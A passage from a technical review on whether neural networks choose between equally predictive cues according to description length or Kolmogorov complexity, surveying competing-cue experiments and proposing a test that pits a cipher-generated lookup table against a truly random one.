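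The difficulty of sampling is a weak explanation for why these studies used other measures, and none of them gives it as a reason. Most cues of interest are probably too rare to turn up in a hundred million random networks. With 32 input bits, a function is already a string of 4.3 billion outputs, and two random networks will seldom agree on all of them unless the function is nearly trivial. This prevents researchers from counting how often random weights produce each cue, but they don't need that count to write out the two rules in a chosen language and train networks on both.

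A more convincing reason, also inferred, is that natural pairs of cues differ in every relevant respect at once. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) trained a network on film reviews in which the word "film" appeared in every review of one sentiment and in none of the other. On test reviews where word and sentiment disagreed, the network judged the sentiment correctly only 19.7 per cent of the time, so it had mostly learned the word. Checking for one word takes a shorter program, uses less of the input and is easier to learn than judging a reviewer's opinion. Any theory of simplicity therefore predicts the result, and measuring description length would not have ruled any of them out. Dasgupta and colleagues measured the preference purely from behaviour and left its causes as an open question.

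Paren nearly states this reason. He lists seven definitions of "simple" from earlier work, including linear pieces, low frequency, V-information and Kolmogorov complexity, and finds no consensus. He argues that they all reflect the information needed to describe a function, so they are probably highly correlated except on carefully constructed functions. He offers no measurements to support this claim, but it is plausible for typical functions and helps explain why researchers treat the measures as interchangeable. However, competing-cue experiments often use carefully constructed functions, and his own parities are among the clearest examples of rules that are short to write but hard to learn.

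Measuring ease of learning also takes little computation. Hermann and Lampinen say that examining an untrained network can be a quick way to predict which features a model might use. Paren describes availability as a way to sidestep the disagreement over what "simple" means. The measure has a good but narrow record, since Hermann and Lampinen's evidence is the order of three image properties in two architectures, plus one pair of cues made of bits. Researchers who only want to know which cue a network will pick have little reason to go further, but the measure tells them less about why the network picks that cue, because it comes from the network itself.

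Valle Pérez, Mingard and their colleagues did compute complexity, but their titles and designs suggest that they wanted to explain why networks generalise, which they could study with one target at a time. Paren cites both lines of work and uses cues whose lengths are easy to count, but he designed the two-cue experiment to find out when networks learn the more predictive cue, so the cues could not be equally predictive.

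## Competing-cue experiments that did compute a description length

A few studies trained networks on competing cues and also counted bits or parameters, but they used very different reference languages. Most used a neural network to do the counting, often the same kind as the one whose choices were being predicted. Only one used a language unrelated to networks. The reference language determines whether a result is evidence about Kolmogorov complexity or only about what is easy for networks to learn.

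### Counting parameters

Scimeca and colleagues used drawings of squares, ellipses and triangles on a black background, which differed in colour, scale, shape and orientation. In the training images, these four cues always varied together, as in the example of the small blue triangle, so the images form the diagonal of a grid of all possible combinations. They trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them together.

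All three networks scored close to 100 per cent on the colour labels. The fully connected network and the vision Transformer scored at chance on the other cues, while the ResNet20 also responded somewhat to scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out, scale became the preferred cue and the order of the rest stayed the same.

They defined the complexity of a cue as the lowest K(f) of any function f that labels the training images almost perfectly. Nobody can compute that, so they counted parameters instead of bits and searched only among ResNet20s of different widths. The smallest network to get below 1 per cent training error had 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even 273,000 parameters were not enough. The ResNet20 favoured the cues in the same order, from colour to orientation.

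The match is encouraging, but four cues have only 24 possible orders, so an irrelevant measure would match by chance one time in 24. Most people would have expected colour to come first, and the other three cues have only six possible orders, which raises that chance to one in six. The researchers could have run a second test on their photographs of faces, where networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, but they did not measure the complexity of those cues.

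The measure is also coarse. Doubling the number of channels in a convolutional network roughly quadruples its parameters, and 4,600 and 17,600 are each about four times the previous count, so the number of channels probably doubled at each step of the search. By a rough calculation, a ResNet20 with a single channel in its first layers has about 1,200 parameters. Colour may therefore need fewer parameters than this search could show.

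Scimeca and colleagues argue that simple cues take up more of the weight space, which makes training more likely to find them. To check this, they trained a ResNet20 to follow one cue, shifted its weights in a random direction and retrained it on the diagonal images. They estimated the size of that cue's region by how far they could shift the weights before the retrained network switched cues. This gave the order colour, shape, scale, orientation, whereas the networks' choices put scale before shape. The distance covers only the area around one solution, not the cue's whole share of weight space, so the mismatch does not refute the argument. But the parameter counts match the networks' choices better than they match the estimated region sizes, which are supposed to explain those choices.

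A list of the weights gives an upper bound on K, as in Musat's proof, but the bound is loose. A few lines of code can find a non-black pixel and read its colour, which takes far less space than 1,200 weights. It is also unclear whether scale would come before shape in an ordinary programming language. The number of coloured pixels depends on both, so a program for either cue has to separate them.

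### The learner's own code length

Parameters are a crude unit because one weight can hold many bits of information or almost none. The prequential code length avoids the problem by never describing the weights at all. Suppose that Alice has a list of inputs with their labels, and Bob has only the inputs. They start with identical untrained networks and agree on every detail of the training procedure, including the random seeds. Alice sends the first label uncompressed, and both train their networks on it. Their networks are still identical, so Alice can use her network's predictions to compress the second label, and Bob can decode it with his. They retrain and go on to the third. The total length is

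L = Σ log₂(1/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that a network trained on the first i − 1 examples gives to the i-th label.

The code is shorter when the network learns the rule from fewer examples. Suppose a network guesses the first 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, then predicts the rest correctly with 99 per cent confidence. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits and encoding the other 900 takes 13, for a total of 113 bits. If the network needs 500 examples to learn the rule, the total rises to 507 bits.

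Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, used this code on networks that turn one sequence of symbols into another. Their training sets were tiny and fitted several rules perfectly:

- **Counting or memorising.** The only training example maps a row of 40 a's to a row of 40 b's. A network can learn to write one b for each a, or to write 40 b's whatever the input.
- **Middle or fifth symbol.** Each of the four training inputs has nine symbols, and the answer is the symbol in the middle, which is also the fifth. Longer and shorter inputs separate the two rules.
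- **Applying or ignoring "thrice".** Forty symbols each have a translation, and the word "thrice" in front of a symbol means that the translation appears three times. The network sees "thrice" with 36 of the symbols, then has to deal with it in front of the other four.

For each rule, Kharitonov and Chaabouni sent the ambiguous training examples first and then the answers that the rule gives on the test inputs. The table shows how many bits those answers took, converted from their figures and averaged over 100 training runs. Attention lets a network look back at any part of the input. The limits for convolutional networks and Transformers in the counting task cover training rows of 10 to 40 symbols.

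| Network | Count | Memorise | Middle | Fifth | Apply "thrice" | Ignore "thrice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0 | 141 | 45 | 89 | 62 | 56 |
| LSTM with attention | 11 | 175 | 38 | 83 | 90 | 102 |
| Convolutional | over 855 | under 2 | 292 | 0 | 2 | 72 |
| Transformer | over 163 | under 17 | 7 | 51 | 213 | 9 |

The networks' answers agreed with these lengths. Nearly all the LSTMs counted, while more than 90 per cent of the convolutional networks and Transformers memorised. Every convolutional network gave the fifth symbol, and 69 per cent of the Transformers consistently gave the middle one. The code length also showed weaker preferences. Only 5 per cent of the LSTMs without attention followed the middle-symbol rule perfectly and none followed the fifth-symbol rule, but the middle-symbol answers took half as many bits to encode as the fifth-symbol answers.

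Kharitonov and Chaabouni conclude that a learner faced with ambiguous data tends to follow the rule with the shorter description. However, their measurements do little to explain this tendency, because the network has already trained on the ambiguous examples before Alice, the sender, transmits the first test answer. They point out that if she sent all the test answers in one block, the code length would be the trained network's error against the rule being tested, so the code is a sensitive measure of a preference the network already has.

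Their results do bear on K in another way. The convolutional networks chose the fifth symbol, while the Transformers tended to choose the middle one. A cue's K doesn't depend on which network is trained, so K cannot have predicted both choices. In Python, `x[4]` is shorter than `x[len(x)//2]`, so K would predict the convolutional networks' choice but not the Transformers'. One could use a different reference language for each architecture, but then a cue's description length for one architecture would predict nothing about another.

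The rule the LSTMs learned also depended on the length of the training example. After one example that mapped 10 a's to 20 b's, 95 per cent of the LSTMs without attention learned to add ten. After one that mapped 20 a's to 40 b's, 94 per cent learned to double. Writing the number 20 instead of 10 takes only about one extra bit, which is a poor explanation for so large a reversal. Changing the networks' size or dropout (switching off random units during training), neither of which is related to the rules, reversed only 3 preferences in 136 settings, but low dropout shifted networks from the middle symbol towards the fifth.

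### Is the measure circular?

A code length computed by training the same network measures how quickly that network learns the cue. Finding that the network prefers the cue with the shorter code may therefore add nothing to the earlier findings on availability and training time.

The best reply is to measure each cue alone and then predict what happens when the cues compete. This prediction could fail, because a network might blend the two cues, or might readily learn a cue on its own but never learn it when a stronger cue is present. A successful prediction is therefore a real finding, even if the measure came from the same kind of network.

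Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, made predictions of this kind for pre-trained language models. The task was to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In the starting data, a target cue, such as agreement between verb and subject, always appeared with a superficial one, such as a particular opening word. The researchers then added ungrammatical sentences that had only the superficial cue, and recorded how many it took for the model to rely on the target cue.

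Lovering and colleagues computed a code length for each cue from separate classifiers. Over 20 pairs of cues, the ratio of the two lengths predicted how much counter-evidence a model would need, with rank correlations of −0.82 for the model BERT and −0.67 for the model T5 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). When the target cue had the shorter code, the models adopted it even when there were no counterexamples and both cues were equally predictive. Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown the relationship to be causal.

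This answers the objection that the measure is empty, but the measure is still not K. The same researchers trained an LSTM on rows of ten numbers and found a code length of 290 bits for the cue "contains a 1" and about 398,000 bits for "the first number equals the last". The second figure is roughly twice the number of bits needed to send all 200,000 labels uncompressed, because networks trained on few examples made confident mistakes. In Python, the two rules are `1 in s` and `s[0]==s[-1]`, which differ in length by five characters.

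The two kinds of length also lead to different predictions. Lovering and colleagues set the first-equals-last cue against "contains a 2", and the LSTM kept making errors even when a large portion of the training examples contradicted the rival cue. If program length determined which cue the LSTM used, a few dozen counterexamples should have been enough to offset the five extra characters.

Paren's parity cues would probably show the same gap. If a network needs thousands of examples before it does better than guessing, the prequential length of a ten-bit parity for that network is thousands of bits instead of 8. That length would correctly predict that the network neglects the cue.

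### Predicting when a network switches cues

The most exact predictions come from experiments that Marty and colleagues published in March 2026. They used images of handwritten digits, each coloured red or green and labelled by whether the digit is 5 or higher. The images come from two environments with opposite colour conventions, so red means a high digit in one and a low digit in the other.

Some versions also have a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the edge of the image. Each environment has its own bank of random watermark patterns. A network that has memorised the banks can use the watermark to identify which colour convention applies, then predict the label from the colour.

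They studied two setups with competing cues. In the first, there is no watermark and three-quarters of the images come from one environment, so colour predicts the label correctly 75 per cent of the time and the digit's shape always does. In the second, the environments are equally common, so colour is useless by itself. Shape predicts the label correctly 85 per cent of the time, and the watermark and colour together always do.

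To predict the size of training set at which a network switches from the simpler cue to the more predictive one, they proceeded as follows:

1. For each cue, they made a dataset in which they shuffled everything else, so that only this cue predicted the label.
2. They trained new networks on larger and larger samples of that dataset and added up the excess cost, Σ(ℓᵢ − ℓ_N). Here ℓᵢ is the cost per label after i examples and ℓ_N the cost once the network has learned the cue. The sum is the description length of the cue. In the earlier example with 100 guesses, it comes to about 99 bits.
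3. They measured how many bits per label the resulting network needs on the original images.
4. For every size of training set, they found the cue with the lowest total. They included half-learned versions of each cue, such as a network that recognises only the rough outlines of digits.

They then trained ordinary networks on the original images, in which the cues compete. They shuffled one cue at a time in the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy to find out which cue a network relied on. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, and their values were close. This is a strong result because the method predicts the number of examples at which networks switch cues, not just which cue wins, and does so without training any network on the competing cues.

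Part of the correlation comes from differences in predictiveness, though. Suppose the shape rule is perfect and takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the colour rule. The network should then switch from colour to shape after about 1,230 examples if colour is right 75 per cent of the time, and after about 2,130 if it is right 90 per cent of the time. Nearly any theory would predict that a network relies longer on a more accurate shortcut.

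The number of watermark patterns is a better test of complexity, and it is the part of the experiment that comes closest to K. Because the patterns are random, the counting argument for random strings applies to them. A program that assigns 200 random patterns to the right banks will almost certainly need about 200 bits or more, in any language fixed beforehand, and a list of one bank is enough to assign them all and takes 3,200 bits. Going from 1 pattern per bank to 100 therefore makes the shortest program longer. As the theory predicts, networks switched to the watermark later when the banks were larger.

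This result is consistent with an explanation based on K, but also with one based on ease of learning. With a larger bank, each pattern appears in fewer images, so a network needs more images to see every pattern, which would produce the same delay.

The competing cues were never equally predictive, so Marty and colleagues did not test the basic prediction that a network uses the shorter of two equally predictive rules at every size of training set. They acknowledge that their theory assumes a network uses one cue at a time, whereas real networks shifted gradually and blended cues near the switch. They also acknowledge that they used only small images and fully connected networks with two hidden layers, because each point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch. They suggest that pretraining can shorten the learner's description of a complex cue, which means that this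 kind of description length depends on a network's history as well as its design.

### Complexity before training

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured the network before training rather than the cues. Each of their images shows a handwritten digit next to a column of pixels in one shade of grey, and they call this shade the colour. The network has to output a number that rises with the digit. In the training data, the shade gives the same number in 97 per cent of images and is random in the other 3 per cent.

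They varied the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted total, and multiplied that total by a constant. With some functions, such as tanh and the sine, a larger constant makes an untrained network's output more irregular. They measured this irregularity by recording the output along straight lines through the space of possible images and computing the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resulting sequence.

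In Teney and colleagues' experiment, networks with low complexity before training relied on the shade. Those with medium complexity recognised the digit most accurately, and accuracy fell at higher complexity. Mingard and colleagues had weakened the simplicity bias in a similar way, but with one target at a time. Teney and colleagues' result is good evidence that the bias also affects the choice between competing cues.

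This experiment is weaker evidence about description length, because the Lempel-Ziv score was computed for the untrained network and not for either cue. The researchers explain the peak as the point where the complexity the network is biased toward matches the digit's. But they didn't measure the digit's complexity separately, so they could have given the same explanation wherever the peak appeared. Sensitivity could also explain the result, as it could in Mingard and colleagues' experiment.

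Changing the constant in the experiment changes which cue the network uses, but not the shortest program for each cue. K could therefore predict the choice only for networks that already have a strong enough bias towards simplicity.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched for activation functions that would favour a particular cue. Their images, much like those of Shah and colleagues, combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ReLU network again relied on the digit alone.

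The researchers then used an outer training loop to adjust the shape of the activation function, rewarding functions that led to good accuracy on images where only the photograph predicted the class. Networks trained with the resulting function made much more use of the photograph, although with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digit. This work measures complexity by total variation, which is how much a network's output rises and falls along a line between two training examples. Total variation is not a description length, so the experiment shows that the preference can change, but not that the length of the rules causes the change.

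### Counting bits in a grammar

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) used a reference language that does not involve a neural network. They trained Transformers to predict each next word in sentences such as "my zebra by the yak swims". The verb could agree with its subject, the zebra, or with the most recent noun, the yak. Both rules always gave the right verb in the training sentences. A test sentence that begins "my zebra by the yaks" distinguishes them, because the first rule gives "swims" and the second gives "swim".

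Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars that generate whole sentences, because these networks had to predict every word. For the subject rule, they wrote a context-free grammar, which builds sentences from nested phrases and can reuse the same phrase in different places. For the most-recent-noun rule, they wrote a regular grammar, which produces a sentence one word at a time. With a varied set of sentences, the context-free grammar needed 38 rules and the regular grammar needed 63, even though the most-recent-noun rule looks simpler on its own.

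They gave larger grammars lower prior probabilities, and multiplied each grammar's prior by the probability that the grammar assigns to the training data. Taking logarithms turns this product into a two-part code, with one length for the grammar and another for the data. They also included a flat grammar, which lists every sentence pattern, and a one-state grammar, which allows any type of word to follow any other. The table gives the lengths in bits, converted from their logarithms and rounded.

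| Grammar | 120 patterns: grammar | 120 patterns: data | 120 patterns: total | 12 patterns: grammar | 12 patterns: data | 12 patterns: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free (subject) | 529 | 922 | 1,451 | 244 | 49 | 293 |
| Regular (most recent noun) | 893 | 889 | 1,782 | 274 | 43 | 317 |
| Flat | 6,589 | 828 | 7,417 | 405 | 43 | 449 |
| One-state | 84 | 3,314 | 3,398 | 74 | 175 | 248 |

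With 120 sentence patterns, the context-free grammar has the shortest total description length, and the Transformers made the main verb agree with the subject almost 100 per cent of the time. With 12 patterns, they did so about half the time, showing no preference for either rule. Ahuja and colleagues count this as matching the prediction too, because the one-state grammar, which contains neither rule, has the shortest total in that case. The same grammars had the shortest totals under all 49 settings of the prior that they tried.

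The result for 12 patterns is less convincing than the one for 120. The context-free grammar is about 24 bits shorter than the regular one, yet the Transformers showed no preference between them. If probabilities followed 2^(−L), the odds would be roughly 24 million to one in favor of the context-free grammar. The one-state grammar is also an unlikely description of what the Transformers learned, since a network trained on 50,000 sentences would surely have learned some word order.

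Even the clear result depends on how one counts the data. Ahuja and colleagues followed earlier work on how children learn language and counted each sentence pattern once, so that the grammars would describe structure rather than frequency. The context-free grammar needs 364 fewer bits for the rules but 33 more for the data. If each pattern were counted eleven times, the regular grammar would have the shorter total. The Transformers saw each of the 120 patterns about 400 times on average, so a two-part code for their training sentences would be shorter with the most-recent-noun rule, which they did not learn.

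Another experiment supports the idea that the subject rule is simpler only when a network has to account for whole sentences. Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on several ambiguous language tasks with five training objectives. Only the objective that required predicting every word consistently led to rules based on sentence structure. Networks that had to produce only the answer or one missing word often failed to learn such rules. The researchers did not compute grammar lengths for these comparisons, and they describe the link between grammar length and the Transformers' behaviour as a correlation.

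The grammar code is closer to K than the other measures, because it encodes the competing rules explicitly in a language chosen without reference to the network. Its lengths are still upper bounds. Ahuja and colleagues searched for shorter grammars using an algorithm that merges parts of a grammar, and reached the same conclusions apart from small differences.

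## Whether a clean test is feasible

The grammar experiment had two equally predictive rules and a code that nobody had fitted to the network, but it compared a single pair of rules, which also differed in other ways. A clean test of whether networks adopt the cue with the shorter description would have to meet four conditions:

1. Both cues give the right label on every training example.
2. The experimenter settles which cue has the shorter description before training starts, in a reference language that does not involve the network.
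3. The cues match on everything else that might explain a preference, such as class balance, sensitivity and the number of input bits they use.
4. The experiment covers many pairs of cues.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Training a network from a thousand starting points shows how reliably it prefers one cue, but all thousand runs test the same pair of cues. A theory unrelated to the network's choices would still predict the preferred cue for about half of all pairs. With 20 pairs, it would have only a 2 per cent chance of being right 15 or more times. Detecting a modest effect takes more pairs. If description length predicted the preferred cue in 70 per cent of pairs, within the range Alaskandarani and Dingle found for other maps, an experimenter would need about 40 pairs for a four-in-five chance of distinguishing it from guessing at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

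### A case with four input bits

A case with four input bits is small enough to run on a laptop. Let cue A be the first bit and cue B the parity of the other three. Written as strings of outputs, they are:

A: 0000000011111111

B: 0110100101101001

The training set consists of the 8 inputs that contain an even number of 1s, on which the cues agree. The cues give opposite answers on the other 8 inputs. The training labels don't constrain the answers on those inputs, so 2^8 = 256 functions fit the labels, including both cues.

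Random sampling works well here, because a hundred million draws produce each function of four bits about 1,500 times on average. An experimenter can estimate the prior odds of the two cues by counting, then train the network many times on the eight labels and check whether it learns each cue in the same proportion. This would test whether prior odds predict cue choice for a pair chosen in advance.

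It would not isolate description length, though, because other explanations also predict that a network would choose A. The Lempel-Ziv scores are 12 bits for A and 24 for B, so the simplicity explanation predicts A. But A also has a lower sensitivity (1 against 3) and uses one input bit instead of three. Even a method that ignores simplicity, copying the majority label of the nearest training inputs, would reproduce A on all eight test inputs. Each test input differs by a single bit from four training inputs, and three of those four have the label that A predicts.

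In *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a measure of task difficulty that does not depend on the learner. It is the negative logarithm of the share of hypotheses that generalise well among those that fit the training data. If all functions are weighted equally and only an exact match counts as generalising well, the share is 1 in 256 for either cue, which gives a difficulty of 8 bits. This is a useful baseline, because a learner with no bias would learn each cue in about 1 of every 256 runs. But the difficulty is the same for both cues, so it cannot predict which one a network prefers.

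Four input bits are also too few for K to mean much, because copying out a table of 16 labels takes only 16 bits. Larger tables make K more meaningful but soon make it impossible to estimate P(f) by counting.

With seven input bits, an experimenter could at least control for sensitivity, one of the rival explanations. If each cue has its own block of input bits, any two tables of labels can be set against each other, so the experimenter could look for pairs with equal sensitivity but very different Lempel-Ziv scores. Random draws rarely produce tables with low scores, and listing every string is impractical beyond 30 or 40 bits, but the sampler that Erturk and colleagues built can find low-scoring tables several hundred bits long.

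They point out that the choice of sampling measure matters. Strings that are simple by one measure but complex by another can be so rare among all the complex ones that sampling by the second measure never finds them, while sampling by the first finds many. An experimenter would therefore need to collect tables by each measure in turn. This could fairly test Lempel-Ziv complexity against sensitivity, but it would not test K, because a table with a high Lempel-Ziv score may still have a short program.

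### Ordering two rules by counting

Although K is uncomputable, we can be almost certain which of two rules has the lower K if we choose one for its short program and the other at random. The length of the program is an upper bound on the first rule's K. For the second rule, toss a coin to fill in a table of m labels, one for each value of the cue. By the counting argument, few such tables have a short program. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the bound as

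P(K ≤ m − c) < 2^(−c).

For example, a cue made of 14 bits has 2^14 = 16,384 possible values. With c = 40, the chance that a random table of that size has a K of 16,344 bits or less is under one in a trillion, so any rule with a program of up to 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits, is almost certainly simpler than the table. More classes would allow a smaller table. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) puts the complexity of N typical random labels at about N times the logarithm of the number of classes. With 16 classes, each entry adds four bits, so 4,096 entries are enough.

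The additive constant matters less here than when both rules are short. The counting bound contains no constant and holds in any language the experimenter fixes before tossing the coins. The choice of language affects only the length of the short program, which the experimenter can measure by writing it in Python, Lisp and C. Even with ten languages, the chance that the random table is unexpectedly simple in at least one of them is less than ten times 2^(−c).

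Fixing the languages in advance is essential. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that any probability distribution can be read as a preference for simplicity, because one can give each outcome a codeword of about log₂(1/probability) bits. If we built the language this way from a network's own P(f), the network would prefer short descriptions by definition.

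They illustrate the problem with a function on the numbers 0 to 18, in arithmetic modulo 19, that maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The rule f(x) = x fits, but so does f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, which gives f(0) = 9 instead of 0. Most people find the first rule simpler. Yet in a language with x³ − 4x² built in, stating the second rule takes only two more numbers, −6 and 9. Stating the first rule with the general formula for a straight line, ax + b, also takes two numbers, 1 and 0.

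Counting can show only that a particular string probably has a high K. Gregory Chaitin proved that each formal system has a limit, and that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a K above it. Finzi and colleagues write that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, well below the figure of 16,344.

### A table that only looks random

Suppose that a network can use either the first bit of one block or a random lookup table for another block of 14 bits. The table is clearly more complex, but it is also worse by the rival measures. Flipping any one of its bits changes the label about half the time, so its sensitivity is about 7, compared with 1 for the first-bit rule. It also has a high Lempel-Ziv score, and a network has to see every entry to learn the whole table. The watermark banks that Marty and colleagues used had a similar problem, because larger banks also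 took more examples to learn.

To separate K from the rival measures, one needs a table that has a short program but looks random to the learner. Cryptographers have such tables. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short key into a long string that no feasible computation can tell from coin tosses, except with a negligible advantage. Paren suggests cryptographic functions as a valuable place to look next after parity. Searches of preprints found no experiment that sets a pseudorandom cue against a truly random one, although one may exist on a blog or forum. The design below, and the reasoning about its likely results, is therefore an untested proposal:

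1. Give each input two blocks of 14 bits, one for each cue.
2. Shuffle a list of 8,192 zeros and 8,192 ones, using coin tosses or physical noise. This is the random table.
3. Shuffle an identical list using a cipher with a secret random key of 128 bits. This is the cipher table.
4. Train a network on inputs for which the two tables give the same label. There are 2^27 of these, about 134 million.
5. Test it on inputs for which the tables disagree.
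6. Repeat with new tables and a new key for each pair, swapping the two blocks in half of the runs.

A compact cipher, its key and the shuffling code should fit into 1,000 characters of Python, so the cipher table's K is at most about 8,000 bits. Requiring equal numbers of zeros and ones removes only about 7 bits of randomness from the other table, so its K is almost certainly above 16,300 bits. The two kinds of table therefore differ in K by more than 8,000 bits, but they have the same class balance and, on average, almost exactly the same sensitivity, Lempel-Ziv complexity and training time.

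This is also the only kind of pair that could match on every measure anyone could feasibly compute, because a table with a short program that resembles a random table on all of them is pseudorandom by definition.

The coin tosses must be real, because the random numbers in ordinary software come from short programs. Finzi and colleagues describe how JAX, a machine-learning library, generates these numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the random seed as the key. An experimenter who filled in the "random" table with JAX would be comparing two cipher tables. Likewise, if Marty and colleagues generated the watermark patterns with ordinary software, the K of a bank would stop rising once the bank took up more space than the generator and its seed.

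*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that have perfectly memorised the same random labels still differ substantially on unseen inputs. The test should therefore use only new combinations of block values that appeared in training. Each network should also learn each table when that table is the only cue, because a network that does not might memorise whole training examples and follow neither table on the test.

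### Why a tie is likely

If K itself determined the choice, with probabilities proportional to 2^(−K), the odds in favour of the cipher table would exceed 2^8,000 to one.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) supports this with a theorem that sharpens the earlier result on weight decay. For looped networks with fixed precision, the smallest possible weight penalty for a function, in suitable units, approaches K / log₂ K as K grows. If constants are small enough to ignore, the cipher table needs roughly half the penalty of the random one, so a training run that found the best possible weights would learn the cipher table.

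But training may not find those weights. Musat also found no easy way to derive a preference for short programs from random weights in such networks. As these networks grow, drawing their weights independently produces either almost no networks with a small penalty or almost only networks that never output anything.

Cryptography gives a strong reason to expect that training will miss the cipher table's advantage. Suppose networks did prefer cipher tables, following them in 60 per cent of runs. Anyone could then test a table of unknown origin by setting it against a fresh random table, training a network and recording which table it followed. On average, the network would follow the unknown table half the time if that table came from coin tosses, and 60 per cent of the time if it came from the cipher. Training would therefore distinguish cipher output from coin tosses, which a secure cipher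 prevents. Finzi and colleagues make the same argument about sorting. If a sorting program ran measurably slower on pseudorandom numbers, its running time would distinguish them from random ones.

The argument applies to any architecture and any feasible training method. A run of 10^18 operations could try only a tiny fraction of the 3 × 10^38 possible keys. The argument assumes that the cipher is secure, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. If it is, K cannot determine cue choice in every case, because here an enormous difference in K would have no effect. But K may still predict the choice between ordinary cues well, because their short programs are easier to find.

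Researchers who study the simplicity bias would probably also expect a tie. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect that networks will not predict the output of a good generator. The cipher test would therefore rule out a literal reading of K but not the theory they defend.

### Limits on running a program and on finding it

One repair is to count only programs that run fast enough. Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) relies on functions that can be computed in time T but have high K^t when t is much smaller than T. If t is too small to run the cipher, both tables in our experiment have high K^t, so it predicts a tie.

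However, ciphers run quickly, so once t is large enough, the key and the cipher again form a short program, and K^t favours the cipher table just as K does. Even a shallow network may be able to do this kind of calculation. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) reports a proof by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold that circuits of majority gates, which work much like units with a threshold, can compute pseudorandom functions with only five layers if factoring certain large numbers is hard enough.

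Each label rules out about half of the remaining keys, so a learner with unlimited computing power could identify a 128-bit key from about 150 labels and then predict the whole table. No known method finds the key in a feasible time. More generally, pseudorandom functions are learnable in principle from a moderate number of examples but computationally hard to learn, a point that *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model* traces back to Leslie Valiant in 1984.

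This gap depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), Hirahara and Nanashima showed that sequences from any time-bounded process are learnable if one-way functions do not exist and certain other assumptions hold.

A measure that predicts a tie must therefore limit the search for a program as well as its running time. Finzi and colleagues define such a measure for data X drawn from a known distribution. Among the programs P that run within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises

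|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the length of the program, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data, and E denotes the average over the distribution. They call the first part epiplexity, meaning the structure that a limited observer can extract, and the second part time-bounded entropy. For a cipher, the average covers all possible keys, so the program cannot simply contain the right one. Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom output has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, just like the output of coin tosses.

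This explains the tie, but it makes an independent prediction harder for other cues. Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks, so the estimates again depend on the network. One of their methods uses the same sum of excess losses that Marty and colleagues used as a description length. They call it heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be an upper bound on the model's K. Its estimate is typically several times larger than the one from a more rigorous code, though the two correlate well.

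### What the possible results would show

The cipher test will probably end in a tie, so varying how well the short program is hidden would be more informative. Experiments with cellular automata, rows of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours, suggest that this matters a great deal. A number from 0 to 255 specifies each update rule, so every rule takes eight bits in a language that fixes everything else. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 updates. The models soon learned rule 15, made no progress on rule 30 and kept improving on rule 54 as they used more computation.

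The number of updates matters too. In a separate experiment with only eight updates, a Transformer did learn to run rule 30 forwards. Changing 8 to 48 adds about three bits to the program but may turn a learnable rule into one that looks random. These networks learned one rule at a time, so the results do not show how they would choose between two.

Parity would make a good intermediate cue for the choice experiment. The label would be the parity of 7 hidden positions in a block of 14. This rule has a sensitivity of 7, the same as the average for a random table, but its program is short and its Lempel-Ziv score is at most a few hundred bits. With two blocks, a network would have to find the 7 positions among 28, one of about 1.2 million possible sets. Paren's fully connected networks could reliably find 11 positions among 22, one of about 700,000 possible sets, from 80,000 examples. The parity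 rule may therefore be learnable here, though the second cue could interfere.

The table shows which cue each account predicts when the other option is a random table of 14 bits.

| Cue set against a random table | K | Lempel-Ziv | Sensitivity | Limited search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | First bit | First bit | First bit | First bit |
| Parity of 7 hidden bits | Parity | Parity | Tie | Parity, if training can find it |
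| Cipher table | Cipher table | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Another random table | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |

If networks chose parity over the random table, sensitivity and class balance could not explain the choice, but ease of learning could, because a network might find the parity rule before it had seen every entry of the table. If networks chose the random table despite being able to learn the parity rule on its own, the result would count against both K and Lempel-Ziv complexity.

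If networks showed no preference between the cipher table and the random table, that would be evidence against K determining cue choice. It would not distinguish between sensitivity, Lempel-Ziv complexity and limited search, which all predict this result. If networks clearly favoured the cipher table, the experimenter should first suspect a faulty cipher or an unintended difference between the tables. If the preference remained after those were ruled out, it would be strong evidence for K and also a successful attack on the cipher. None of these accounts predicts a preference for the random table, so that result would also suggest an error.

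Comparing two random tables is a necessary control. One may happen to be slightly easier for a network to learn, and the size of these accidental preferences determines how many pairs the other comparisons need.

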